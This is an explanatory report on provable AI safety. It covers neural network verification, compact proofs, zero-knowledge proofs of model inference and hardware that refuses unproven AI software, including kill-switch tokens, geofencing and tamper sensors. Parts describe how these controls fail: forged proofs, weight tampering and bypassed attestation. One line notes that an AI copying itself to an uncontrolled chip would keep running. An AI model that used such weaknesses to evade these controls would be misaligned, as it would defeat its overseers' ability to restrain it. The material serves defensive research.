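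Training a network to have tight bounds makes such proofs easier but lowers its accuracy. One state-of-the-art network of this kind labels 83.5% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where ordinary classifiers exceed 95%. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label is correct and that changes of 2/255 won't alter it. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, labels 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label is correct and withstands those changes for only 35.5%. In theory, any network can be replaced by one that behaves similarly and has tight interval bounds, but according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, the known construction is likely to be exponentially large.

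Even Llama-3B, with 3 billion weights, is about 22 times the size of the largest image classifier in the competition and about 40,000 times the size of the small vision transformers, which resemble it more closely. Their designers kept these transformers to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the models label only about 60% of test images correctly. Transformers are also harder to verify than plain ReLU networks of the same size. Fixing which units are on reduces a ReLU network to linear arithmetic, but this doesn't work for a transformer because attention multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input.

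Text raises a further difficulty because words, unlike pixels, can't change by tiny amounts, and adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The sentence filter in the competition avoids this by using a language model to convert each sentence into 30 numbers. Its designers reworded questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, converted all the versions, and drew the smallest box that contained the resulting points. The verifier then proves that a small network gives every point in the box the same label. This proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, so a rewording that lands outside the box can still get the wrong label. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper that works towards verifying large GPT models, but none of the benchmarks they describe includes one.

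### From a verdict to a proof

Competition tools don't have to supply a proof when they report that a requirement holds. The organisers accept the verdict unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a wrong verdict may go unnoticed. To catch such errors, one benchmark contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong result or invalid counterexample, including the winner, which had one.

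For proof-carrying code, a verifier would have to produce a certificate that a short, independent program could check. Researchers have begun to develop such certificates, and Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal for the competition. Certificates would let users check a verifier's results without having to trust its code, which would be useful for tools like Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built Vibecheck in two months by having Claude Code write it, and it solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors.

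Rounding can also make a verdict wrong for the running network. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas a chip rounds each result to a limited number of digits. Katz and colleagues warned in 2017 that their own program also used rounded arithmetic and so could not guarantee correct answers. In the two-unit example, rounding might turn an output of 0.5 into 0.50000001, which is harmless if the motor's limit is 0.6 but breaks the requirement if the limit is exactly 0.5. The competition's rules now let a counterexample overturn another tool's verdict only if a standard run of the network violates the requirement with no tolerance. A counterexample that falls short of a violation by less than 0.0001 still earns points but does not overturn other tools' verdicts. In the closest cases, a different chip or software version might still give a different answer.

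### A transformer that finds the largest number

The methods described so far don't require understanding what a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether that understanding would make proofs shorter. They also wanted their proofs to cover all possible inputs, not just those near a chosen example.

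Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. There are 64^4, or 16,777,216, possible lists of four numbers, few enough to test them all. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers then devised 102 ways to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy, and tested their approach on another 604 models that take lists of various lengths.

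Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights of any model of this design never gives a number above the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one model. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so the researchers measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proven |
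|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining bounds | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is 16 times shorter than the second but loses another 25 points.

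The savings come from how the models work. The attention head gives each number in the list a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number increases by 1. It then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their weights. In the list 3, 17, 40, 25, the number 40 gets about 100 million times the weight of 25, so the model answers 40. The head separates 40 from 39 less clearly, because 40 gets only about 3.4 times the weight of 39.

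The second proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. If the model answers 40 when the other places contain only 3s, and also when they contain only 17s, it will answer 40 for a mixture of the two. The last number, 25, stays fixed because the model handles that position differently. The calculation therefore needs to consider only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, of which there are at most 64^3, or 262,144. To save more work, it assumes the least favourable order for the numbers in each list. Some lists that the model gets right then count as wrong, so the bound falls to 95.3%.

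The third proof also uses the way the weights grow. Numbers far below the largest have almost no influence, so the calculation can group them together, assume the worst case for what the head copies from them, and check pairs instead of triples.

A proof about a real language model would need such shortcuts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens could take 10^5000 forms, while there are 10^15 combinations of three tokens and 10^10 combinations of two. But the shortcut through combinations of three relies on the simple structure of a one-layer model, and nobody has found an equivalent for a large model.

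The trick in the last row of the table fixes the same mistake that made the first bound on the two-unit network too loose. Suppose a model's score is the sum of one quantity that depends on x and y and another that depends on y and z. Minimizing each separately is quick, but may use a different value of y for each. If the second quantity depends mostly on y, the researchers add its average over z to the first, so that both use the same y, and only a small remainder has to be bounded separately. This raises the accuracy they can prove from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same amount of calculation.

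### Why small errors add up

An explanation such as "the head gives larger numbers more weight" leaves out small irregularities in the model's weights. An ordinary interpretability study can remove these irregularities and check that the model still works, but a proof has to assume that they harm the model's performance as much as possible.

Suppose 100 components each introduce an error that raises or lowers the score of the correct answer by 0.01. If the directions are unrelated, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. Without information about the directions, a proof must allow for a total of 1. With 10,000 components, the typical total is 1, but the proof must allow for 100.

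Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their tiny models. The attention weights depend on a product of several matrices, which is very close to a simple pattern. Replacing the product with this pattern caused only a small error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the possible error became far larger than the real one, and the proof no longer showed anything useful. Multiplying the matrices out avoided this but made the calculation longer.

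They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in a network. If so, better interpretability would not solve the problem for large models, because there would be nothing further to understand. They suggest that researchers might settle for arguments about how errors typically combine. Such arguments could help estimate how often a model fails, but they would not give the guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro want against an adversary, who could search for an input on which the errors do build up.

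The evidence that understanding a model helps to prove things about it is encouraging but limited. Proofs that left less of the model unexplained tended to be shorter. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. In the clearest case, how closely the attention followed the pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. All the models were one-layer transformers doing a task that people already knew how to program, and the proofs revealed nothing fundamentally new about how the models work.

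*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of how a network works. A program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A precise and faithful explanation gives a high bound, and a simple one makes the calculation short. If the program is correct, a wrong explanation may give a useless bound but never a false one, so researchers could accept explanations from an AI they don't trust. Two other groups had used the method by 2025, but nobody appears to have applied it to a full-sized language model.

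### Accuracy, robustness and safe conduct

A proof of 95.3% accuracy still allows a model to get about 790,000 of the 16.8 million lists wrong, and it doesn't identify them. This may be acceptable for a model that finds the largest of four numbers. But even if somebody proved that an AI agent acts safely in 99.99% of cases, an agent that took a million actions a day could still do something unsafe in 100 of them, and an attacker who could choose its inputs might make it fail much more often. The percentage also depends on which inputs are counted and how much weight each one gets. Gross and colleagues gave every list equal weight, but nobody can identify all the situations an agent will meet or say how likely each one is.

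A classifier can be robust without being correct. If it labels a photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a proof of robustness may show that it gives the same wrong label to every slightly altered version of the photograph.

The aircraft proofs come closer to proving safe conduct because they rule out dangerous advice throughout a region of situations. But they do not show that an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision. That also depends on how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left analyzing the advice and the motion together for future work.

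Researchers have proven that some very small controllers stay safe over time. One set of competition problems pairs a controller with a second network, called a safety certificate, which marks some states of the machine as safe. The verifier must prove that every state marked safe is within the machine's limits, and that the controller's next action from any such state leads to another state marked safe. If both are true, a machine that starts in a state marked safe will stay within its limits at every later step. In 2026, three tools solved all 12 of these problems, proving the requirement in six and finding a violation in the other six.

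These proofs are possible because two to six numbers describe the machine completely, known equations give its next state, and the limits it must stay within are simple inequalities. An AI agent that reads email and runs programs has none of these advantages. Its next state depends on websites, other software and the people who reply to it, and nobody has an inequality that separates an honest message from a deceptive one. Even a much faster verifier would need someone to supply the equations and the limits.

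## What do the cryptographic tools guarantee?

Tegmark and Omohundro use existing cryptographic tools for the checks a provable contract makes before it allows an action. These tools can show that a file has not changed, that a particular party approved it, or that a stated calculation produced a given result, but not that the file or the calculation is safe. Most of them also assume that certain problems are hard to solve, which nobody has proven, so their guarantees are weaker than those of a proof in Lean.

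### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits, called the file's hash. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits (32 bytes). Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, so two people can check that they have the same file by comparing hashes, even if the file is several gigabytes.

There are more possible files than hashes, so some different files must share a hash. The guarantee is only that nobody can find such a pair in practice. The best general method needs about 2^128 attempts. A billion machines, each trying a billion files a second, would take about 11 trillion years. A weakness in the hash function can make the search much faster. In 2017 researchers used such a weakness in SHA-1, an older standard, to produce two different PDF files with the same hash.

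A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer publishes. The signer computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, provided that nobody can forge a signature without that key.

In the widely used elliptic-curve signature schemes, the private key is a secret number, and the public key is the result of adding a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times. Computing the public key is quick, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the private key from it, a task called the discrete logarithm problem. Even if this problem is as hard as it looks, a signature does not show whether the signer was honest or careful, or whether someone had stolen the key.

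### One check for a million devices

Claude's proofs about open-source libraries typically run to 600,000 lines each, and a drone or a DNA synthesiser may have neither the memory nor the time to check one. A signature lets such a device rely on a check that somebody else has already made:

1. A certifying body receives a program and its proof, and runs a proof checker on them.
2. If the checker accepts the proof, the body signs a short statement that contains the program's hash and names the specification.
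3. The device receives the program and the signed statement. It computes the program's hash, compares it with the one in the statement, and checks the signature with a public key stored in its hardware.
4. The device runs the program only if both checks succeed.

The signed statement takes up a few hundred bytes, however long the proof is. If someone alters a single byte of the program after certification, the hashes no longer match and the device will not run it.

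However, the device has to trust the certifying body, unlike a host that checks the proof itself. Anyone who steals the body's private key can certify any program without a proof. Devices could instead require signatures from several bodies that run different checkers, for example three out of five, so that a thief would need to steal three keys.

Mistakes also last longer with a signature than with a proof. After Lean's developers fixed the kernel flaws of July 2026, anyone who had kept a proof could check it again. A device that has only a signature cannot do this, so it needs certificates that expire or an up-to-date list of withdrawn ones. An attacker who cuts the device off from that list could keep a program running after its certificate is withdrawn.

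### Commitments and random checks

A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. For example, a company could hash its model's weights together with a long random number and publish the hash. If it later reveals the weights and the number, anyone can confirm that they match the published hash. The company cannot switch to other weights, because it would need a second file with the same hash. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the weights against the hash.

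A company can also reveal one part of what it has committed to and keep the rest secret. It does this with a Merkle tree, hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. With about a billion entries, showing that one of them belongs to the tree takes 30 further hashes, or about a kilobyte. A commitment does not show that the weights are any good, or even that the company uses them.

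To show that it does use them, the company has to convince a customer that it did a long calculation correctly. Most of the calculation in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, and Rūsiņš Freivalds described a quick way to check such a product in 1977. Take two matrices, writing a semicolon between rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]

Their product is [19 22; 43 50]. Suppose that somebody claims it is C = [19 22; 43 51], with 51 in place of 50. The checker does not multiply A by B. It picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, the two sides always agree. With the wrong C, there are four equally likely outcomes:

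| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

One trial misses the error half the time. Twenty independent trials all miss it with probability 1/2^20, about one in a million.

The same limit applies to wrong products of any size. Suppose some column of C contains an error. Whatever the other entries of r are, switching the entry of r for that column between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero.

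Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the standard method takes n^3 steps, while each trial takes about 3n^2. With n = 10,000, the multiplication takes a trillion steps and 20 trials take about 6 billion. The claimant has to commit to C before the checker chooses r, because someone who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put any error into the second column of C without being caught.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

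A zero-knowledge proof combines commitments with random checks. It must meet three conditions: an honest prover can always convince the checker of a true claim, a false claim passes only with a tiny probability, and the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true. Cryptographers define the last condition by requiring that the checker could have produced a convincing imitation of the exchange without knowing the secret.

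Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the sumcheck protocol, which many of these proofs use for matrix products. The last entry of A × B is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The line 3 + t passes through 3 at t = 0 and 4 at t = 1, and the line 6 + 2t passes through 6 and 8. Multiplying the two lines gives a polynomial:

g(t) = (3 + t)(6 + 2t) = 18 + 12t + 2t^2

The entry is therefore g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50. The prover sends g. The checker confirms this sum, then picks a random t, say 5, and compares g(5) = 128 with the product of the two lines at that point, 8 × 16 = 128.

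A prover who claimed 51 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 18 + 13t + 2t^2, which passes the first check but gives 133 at t = 5. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at at most two points, so if t is chosen at random from p values, the false claim goes undetected with probability at most 2/p. Many real systems do their arithmetic modulo a prime of about 254 bits, which makes this probability negligible. A sum of 2^n terms takes n such rounds.

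To hide the matrices, the prover commits to them in advance, uses random values to mask the numbers it sends, and proves that the two lines match the commitment at the chosen t. For functions that are hard to express as sums and products, the prover instead shows that each input appears with its output in an agreed table.

A prover can also work without a live checker by using a hash of its own messages in place of the checker's random choice. Anyone can then check the proof later, but a cheating prover can try repeatedly in private. An error probability of one in a million would be useless, because a computer can make a million attempts in seconds. With a probability of 1/2^100, a cheating prover making a billion billion attempts a second would need about 40,000 years on average.

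In a sound logic, a false theorem has no valid proof, but a false claim usually does have a short cryptographic proof that the checker would accept. The system is secure only because finding that proof would take too much computing. Tegmark and Omohundro's premise that no AI can prove a falsehood is therefore true of Lean proofs but only a well-supported hope for cryptographic proofs.

### Smart contracts

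A blockchain is a record that many computers keep in identical copies. They add entries in blocks, and each block contains the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry would change every later hash. A smart contract is a program stored in this record. When a user sends it a signed request, the computers all run its code on the same data and record the result they agree on. For instance, a contract could hold a buyer's payment and release it once both buyer and seller have signed, without a bank or court to enforce the deal.

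The guarantee holds as long as operators with enough of the network's computing power or staked money follow the rules. It covers only the record, so if the code contains a bug, every computer runs the bug. Tegmark and Omohundro noted in 2023 that efforts to verify Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, were still incomplete. A contract that pays for a drone delivery also depends on a sensor or a person to report the delivery, and the network can't verify that report.

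A blockchain can reject a payment, but it can't physically stop a drone from taking off. Something inside the drone has to do that, so a provable contract needs secure hardware. Bitcoin adds a block only about every ten minutes, so a flying drone would also have to check most rules itself.

| Tool | What it guarantees | Assumption | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash function | A file that matches the hash is the original file | Nobody can find two files with the same hash | Whether the file is safe |
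| Digital signature | Someone with the private key signed exactly this file | The key is secret and nobody can forge a signature | Whether the signer was right |
| Commitment | The data has not changed since its owner committed to it | Nobody can open the commitment in two ways | Whether the data is good, or in use |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A precise claim about hidden data is true, except with tiny probability | A hard problem, and correct code for stating the claim | Whether the claim is the one that matters |
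| Smart contract | The network runs the published code as written | Enough of the network follows the rules | Bugs in the code and false reports from outside |

### Proving which model gave an answer

People who pay to use a large language model see only its answers, so a provider could save money by secretly running a smaller model. *zkGPT*, a proof system for GPT-2, addresses this fraud. In such systems, the provider publishes a commitment to its model's weights and attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The proof shows that the committed model produced this output from this input, without revealing the weights. A regulator could use the same method to confirm that a company is still running the approved model.

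The difficulty is that the proofs take a lot of computation to produce. Xia and colleagues list 21.8 seconds as the time zkGPT takes to prove one inference by GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier systems because zkGPT covers only a single token and zkLLM covers only particular components of the calculation. DeepProve proves a whole generated answer at once, so it doesn't need a separate proof of the growing text for every new token.

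| System | Model | Proving time | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds to process 2,048 tokens once | Under 200 kB |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | About 0.34 seconds per token | Checked in 1–3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | About 0.70 seconds per token | Checked in 1–3.7 seconds |
| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2, 512 tokens | About 0.30 seconds per token | — |
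| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | About 0.02 seconds per token, according to the company | 4.4–7.9 MiB |

The systems ran on different hardware, with different security levels and input lengths, so their times are not directly comparable. Spreading the work over several machines raised DeepProve's speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. *NanoZK* (2026) instead proves each layer separately. Each proof is only about 3.6 kB, but the time to prove an attention layer grows steeply with the layer's width.

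Attestable's figures would be a major advance if confirmed. They imply proofs for a model 115 times the size of Gemma 3 at about 37 times DeepProve's speed, although on a powerful AI chip instead of ordinary processors. Outsiders have little evidence to test so far. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a critical review of Attestable's August announcement, found that the company had called its benchmarks "alpha results" and had published neither the name of its proof system nor anything a third party could run.

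In independent tests, Xia and colleagues could not get DeepProve to run a model with 7 billion parameters in any configuration they tried. For the small Gemma 3 model, it needed 260 GB of RAM to handle a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes DeepProve and similar products as early-stage infrastructure that cannot yet replace ordinary model serving.

The proofs are slow partly because AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, whereas many proof systems calculate with numbers of about 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. For one step of fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the software must process the layers one at a time. Most systems reduce the work by first rounding the model's numbers to whole numbers. The proof then covers the rounded model, which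 may occasionally give a different answer from the original, so safety tests should use the rounded version.

Proofs about training require even more computation. Proving a fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a three-month training run would take about 250 years on the same hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor picks. The main operations take about 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, but this is a sum of separate measurements on artificial data, not the time of a complete run.

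Auditors could accept less certainty in exchange for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to every intermediate value in a Merkle tree and opens only a few of them, along random paths from the output back to the input. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof about a 7-billion-parameter model, but the provider must send about 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB. One check may miss a fraud, but repeated checks make detection more likely, so the method suits an auditor who can inspect many answers and impose a heavy penalty.

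### The right computation can still be unsafe

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that an output came from the model a company committed to. This can stop the company from swapping in another model, but it doesn't show that the output is safe. If the committed model will explain how to make a nerve agent, a user who asks for instructions can receive them with a valid proof. The proof would also be valid if the model had a flaw that nobody found before the company committed to it. To rule out harmful answers, someone would have to prove that the model itself meets a requirement that excludes them.

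A developer with a formal safety proof for a program could use a zero-knowledge proof to let others verify the result without seeing the code. The developer would prove that it has a program with a certain hash, and that a proof checker accepted a proof that this program meets a given specification. In principle, each device could check the short zero-knowledge proof itself instead of trusting a certifying body's signature.

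Someone still has to write the program that defines the claim, and that program may have bugs. In March 2026, Google researchers announced a more efficient quantum circuit for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. To avoid giving attackers instructions, they kept the circuit secret and published a zero-knowledge proof about it. The proof showed that a program had simulated the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, found every answer correct, and counted the resources the circuit needed.

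Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a proof of an apparently far better circuit. The proof passed Google's own verification, but no such circuit existed. The security firm had used a crafted input to exploit bugs that made the simulation program miscount. The cryptography worked as designed, because the program had in fact run and produced those numbers. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims still stand. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge systems "redistribute" trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems, rather than removing it.

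This case strengthens the argument for formal verification, since a proof that the simulator counts correctly could have ruled out these bugs. It also shows that when a provable contract accepts zero-knowledge proofs, both the program that checks the proof and the program the proof is about need to be verified.

### When hard problems get easier

No proof rules out forging a signature. Anyone can quickly check whether a forgery works, so a fast general method for solving problems with easily checked answers would break every signature scheme. Most experts doubt that such a method exists, but their confidence in particular schemes comes largely from decades of failed attacks by people, which is limited evidence about what a superintelligence could find. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expected every AGI to break codes as well as the best human hackers do.

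Quantum computers are the best-understood threat. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that would quickly solve both the discrete logarithm problem and the factoring problem behind RSA, another common scheme. Running the algorithm requires a far larger and more reliable machine than any that exists, but estimates of the required size keep falling. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) estimates that breaking a common type of elliptic-curve key would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), about a twentieth of earlier estimates. The attack would take minutes. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that Google's best processor, Willow, has 105 qubits, and that the researchers warn against counting on gradual progress.

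A team led by the French company Alice & Bob estimated in a preprint that 22,593 qubits of a special type could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in 3.14 days. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, this assumes that each qubit goes 100 years without one type of error, while the company has so far achieved 44 minutes. If that error occurred about once an hour, the attack would need some 45,000 qubits.

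Hash functions are much less exposed to quantum attacks, because the best known quantum search needs about 2^128 steps to find a file that matches a given 256-bit hash. Proof systems built only from hashes are therefore likely to remain secure, but most proof systems that handle large models use elliptic curves. Xia and colleagues compared the two types on one block of a transformer. The hash-based system took about a third less time to produce a proof, but the proof was seven times as large. They found no hash-based system with public code that could prove the computation of a complete large language model.

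The main replacement signature schemes rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their security depends on the difficulty of problems such as finding a very short step between two points of the grid. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had found a new approach to some of the underlying mathematics. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, the company said this posed no practical threat but left it somewhat less confident in lattices over the long run. Outside experts largely agreed that there was no present threat. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said the algorithm would need more computing than anyone could realistically supply, and Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no better attack on the official standards. The result shows that AI has begun to contribute to the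 mathematics that a signature's security depends on.

Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant methods, which still include lattice-based ones. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that signatures on firmware, the software built into a device, may be hard to update during the device's lifetime. The warning applies directly to a synthesiser or AI chip with the certifying body's public key fixed in its circuits. If somebody learns to forge that body's signatures, every such device will accept uncertified programs until its owner replaces the hardware.

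One precaution is to require two signatures that rely on different mathematical problems, so that a forger has to solve both. Another is to make the algorithms replaceable, which Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls the real measure of readiness. But if a device accepts new algorithms, attackers can try to send it a fake update. The device would normally check an update by verifying a signature made with the old algorithm, so the update has to arrive before anyone can forge that signature.

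## Can hardware refuse to run software that lacks a proof?

Phones and servers already refuse to start software that lacks the right signature. A chip that refuses AI programs that lack a safety proof would use the same mechanism with a stricter test. The refusal must also hold against the chip's owner, which is harder to achieve because the owner may have a laboratory, plenty of time and help from an AI.

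### From power-on to a signed report

Suppose a company installs an AI chip that admits only approved programs. The chip would go through five steps:

1. It starts from its root of trust, a small block of circuitry that contains permanent code, a public key for checking signatures, and a secret key unique to that chip.
2. In secure boot, the permanent code checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. The firmware then checks the operating system in the same way.
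3. Before loading an AI program, the operating system checks the attached proof, or a certifying body's signature on the program's hash.
4. The program runs in memory that other software can't alter.
5. In remote attestation, the chip signs a statement of which software it is running and sends it to a distant party, such as a regulator.

Chipmakers can already buy or copy designs for most of this. *AMD, Google, Microsoft & NVIDIA Announce "Caliptra" Open-Source Root of Trust* (Larabel, 2022) describes a shared design, with public circuit descriptions and firmware, that any manufacturer can build into a processor. Caliptra has to start the chip, measure the code it loads, and report the measurements in signed statements.

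Measuring a program means computing its hash. The root of trust adds each hash to a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = hash(old value followed by the program's hash)

If the chip loads programs A, B and C, the register's final value depends on all three and on their order. Replacing B with a tampered version changes that value, and C can't restore it, because nobody knows how to find an input that produces a chosen hash. A regulator who knows the approved versions can compute the expected value in advance. To get the actual value, the regulator sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs this number together with the register's value. The operator therefore can't reuse a response the chip signed last week, before it loaded something else.

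Attestation takes one signature, however long the calculation, but it is worthless if someone has extracted the chip's secret key. A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip but takes far more computation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts one prototype's overhead at 72 to 94 times normal per GPU.

Checking a long proof each time a program starts would be slow, so Tegmark and Omohundro would have the operating system keep a list of the proofs it has checked. Each entry should contain the hashes of the program and the specification, so the chip repeats the check if either changes. The list becomes part of the trusted base, since anyone who could add an entry could run a program without a proof.

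The chip also has to protect the program after loading it. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the security firm Eclypsium altered a model's weights in the memory of a running Nvidia system in less than a minute. In one test, the altered model told someone with chest pain to stay at home. The attack requires access to particular parts of a data centre and works only when certain protections are off. Nvidia says strong memory protection blocks it. If the attack succeeds, a safety proof for the original model no longer applies, because the chip is running a different model.

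### Guarding a physical action

A provable contract applies the same kind of check to a machine. For example, a DNA synthesiser could have a controller with its own root of trust. A user would submit a sequence with a signed laboratory licence and a proof that the sequence meets the specification, and the controller would run the machine only if both were valid. This works only if nobody can start the machine another way. Engineers would therefore have to build the controller into the parts that do the synthesis, because a separate box on the power cable would be easy to bypass.

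The people who run the contract can also defeat it, for example by choosing a code that is easy to guess. Even a perfect proof that the lock works would not prevent this. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a report that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000.

An owner who can't get past the checks may try to open the device. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. When the sensors detect tampering, the device erases its cryptographic keys, which engineers call zeroisation. Erasing a 32-byte key is much faster than erasing a model of several hundred gigabytes, and has the same effect if the device stores the model only in encrypted form. The device also loses the key it uses for attestation, so it can no longer pass as compliant. In a laboratory, a similar mechanism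 could destroy dangerous chemicals or biological material.

False alarms would be expensive. If each chip had one every 100 years on average, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year. Attackers could also set off the sensors to shut a site down, a risk Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge. Less sensitive sensors would reduce both problems but give a careful intruder a better chance of going undetected. Comparing several kinds of sensor would help, because an intruder would have to fool them all at once.

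### Expiry dates, boundaries and tokens

Tegmark and Omohundro list four applications whose specifications are simple conditions on time, place or supply, so nobody has to define harm.

| Application | The AI stops when | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Mortal AI | Its expiry date passes | A clock the owner can't set back |
| Geofenced AI | The chip leaves a permitted area | A reliable measure of location |
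| Throttled AI | The chip runs out of tokens | Tokens nobody can forge or reuse |
| AI kill switch | The issuer stops sending tokens and the old ones expire | A reliable clock and unforgeable tokens |

For geofencing, they suggest a GPS module inside the protected hardware, but people can imitate GPS signals. A server at a known place can set a firmer limit. It sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, the distance d to the chip satisfies

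d ≤ c × t / 2

where t is the time for the round trip and c is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive sooner. This protection fails if the owner extracts the signing key, because another machine near the server could then answer for a chip on another continent.

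The tokens are signed permissions. Suppose each one allows a particular chip to run for a particular hour. The chip checks the issuer's signature, its own serial number and the time, so the owner can't copy the token to another chip or save it for later. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need 240,000 tokens a day. A regulator could issue them in bulk to an approved project, which would distribute them among its machines. If the regulator stopped issuing tokens, every chip would shut down within the hour. Monthly tokens would keep a hospital's AI running through a network failure, but the kill switch could then take up to a month to work.

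Tegmark and Omohundro compare this dependence on tokens to breeding bacteria that need a rare chemical and so die if they escape. The comparison holds only if every powerful chip needs tokens, because an AI that copied itself to an uncontrolled chip before anyone noticed a problem would keep running.

### What today's chips can withstand

Apple's Secure Enclave protects keys, while Intel's SGX lets a program hide some of its memory from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. Cloud companies offer a broader version called confidential computing, which protects whole virtual machines and, on recent Nvidia chips, the GPU. A customer can use remote attestation to check that the protection is on before sending any data.

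Vendors developed confidential computing so that customers wouldn't have to trust the cloud company. A safety rule needs protection from both the customer and the cloud company, because either may want to break it.

In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that defeated major vendors' attestation. Vendors commonly exclude such attacks from their security guarantees because data centres have locks and guards. This is reasonable for a bank that rents computers, but not when the guards work for the company that the rule is supposed to restrain.

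Other attacks need only software. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* reviews several hardware flaws from 2023 to 2025, including RMPocalypse, which affected confidential computing on processors from Intel's competitor AMD. The system did not fully protect a critical table during start-up, so the cloud operator's software could change entries that should have been protected. Dedicated security chips have had problems too. Tropic Square, which makes the TROPIC01 chip, disclosed that the research team Ledger Donjon had bypassed the chip's secure boot in a laboratory and run firmware of the team's choosing.

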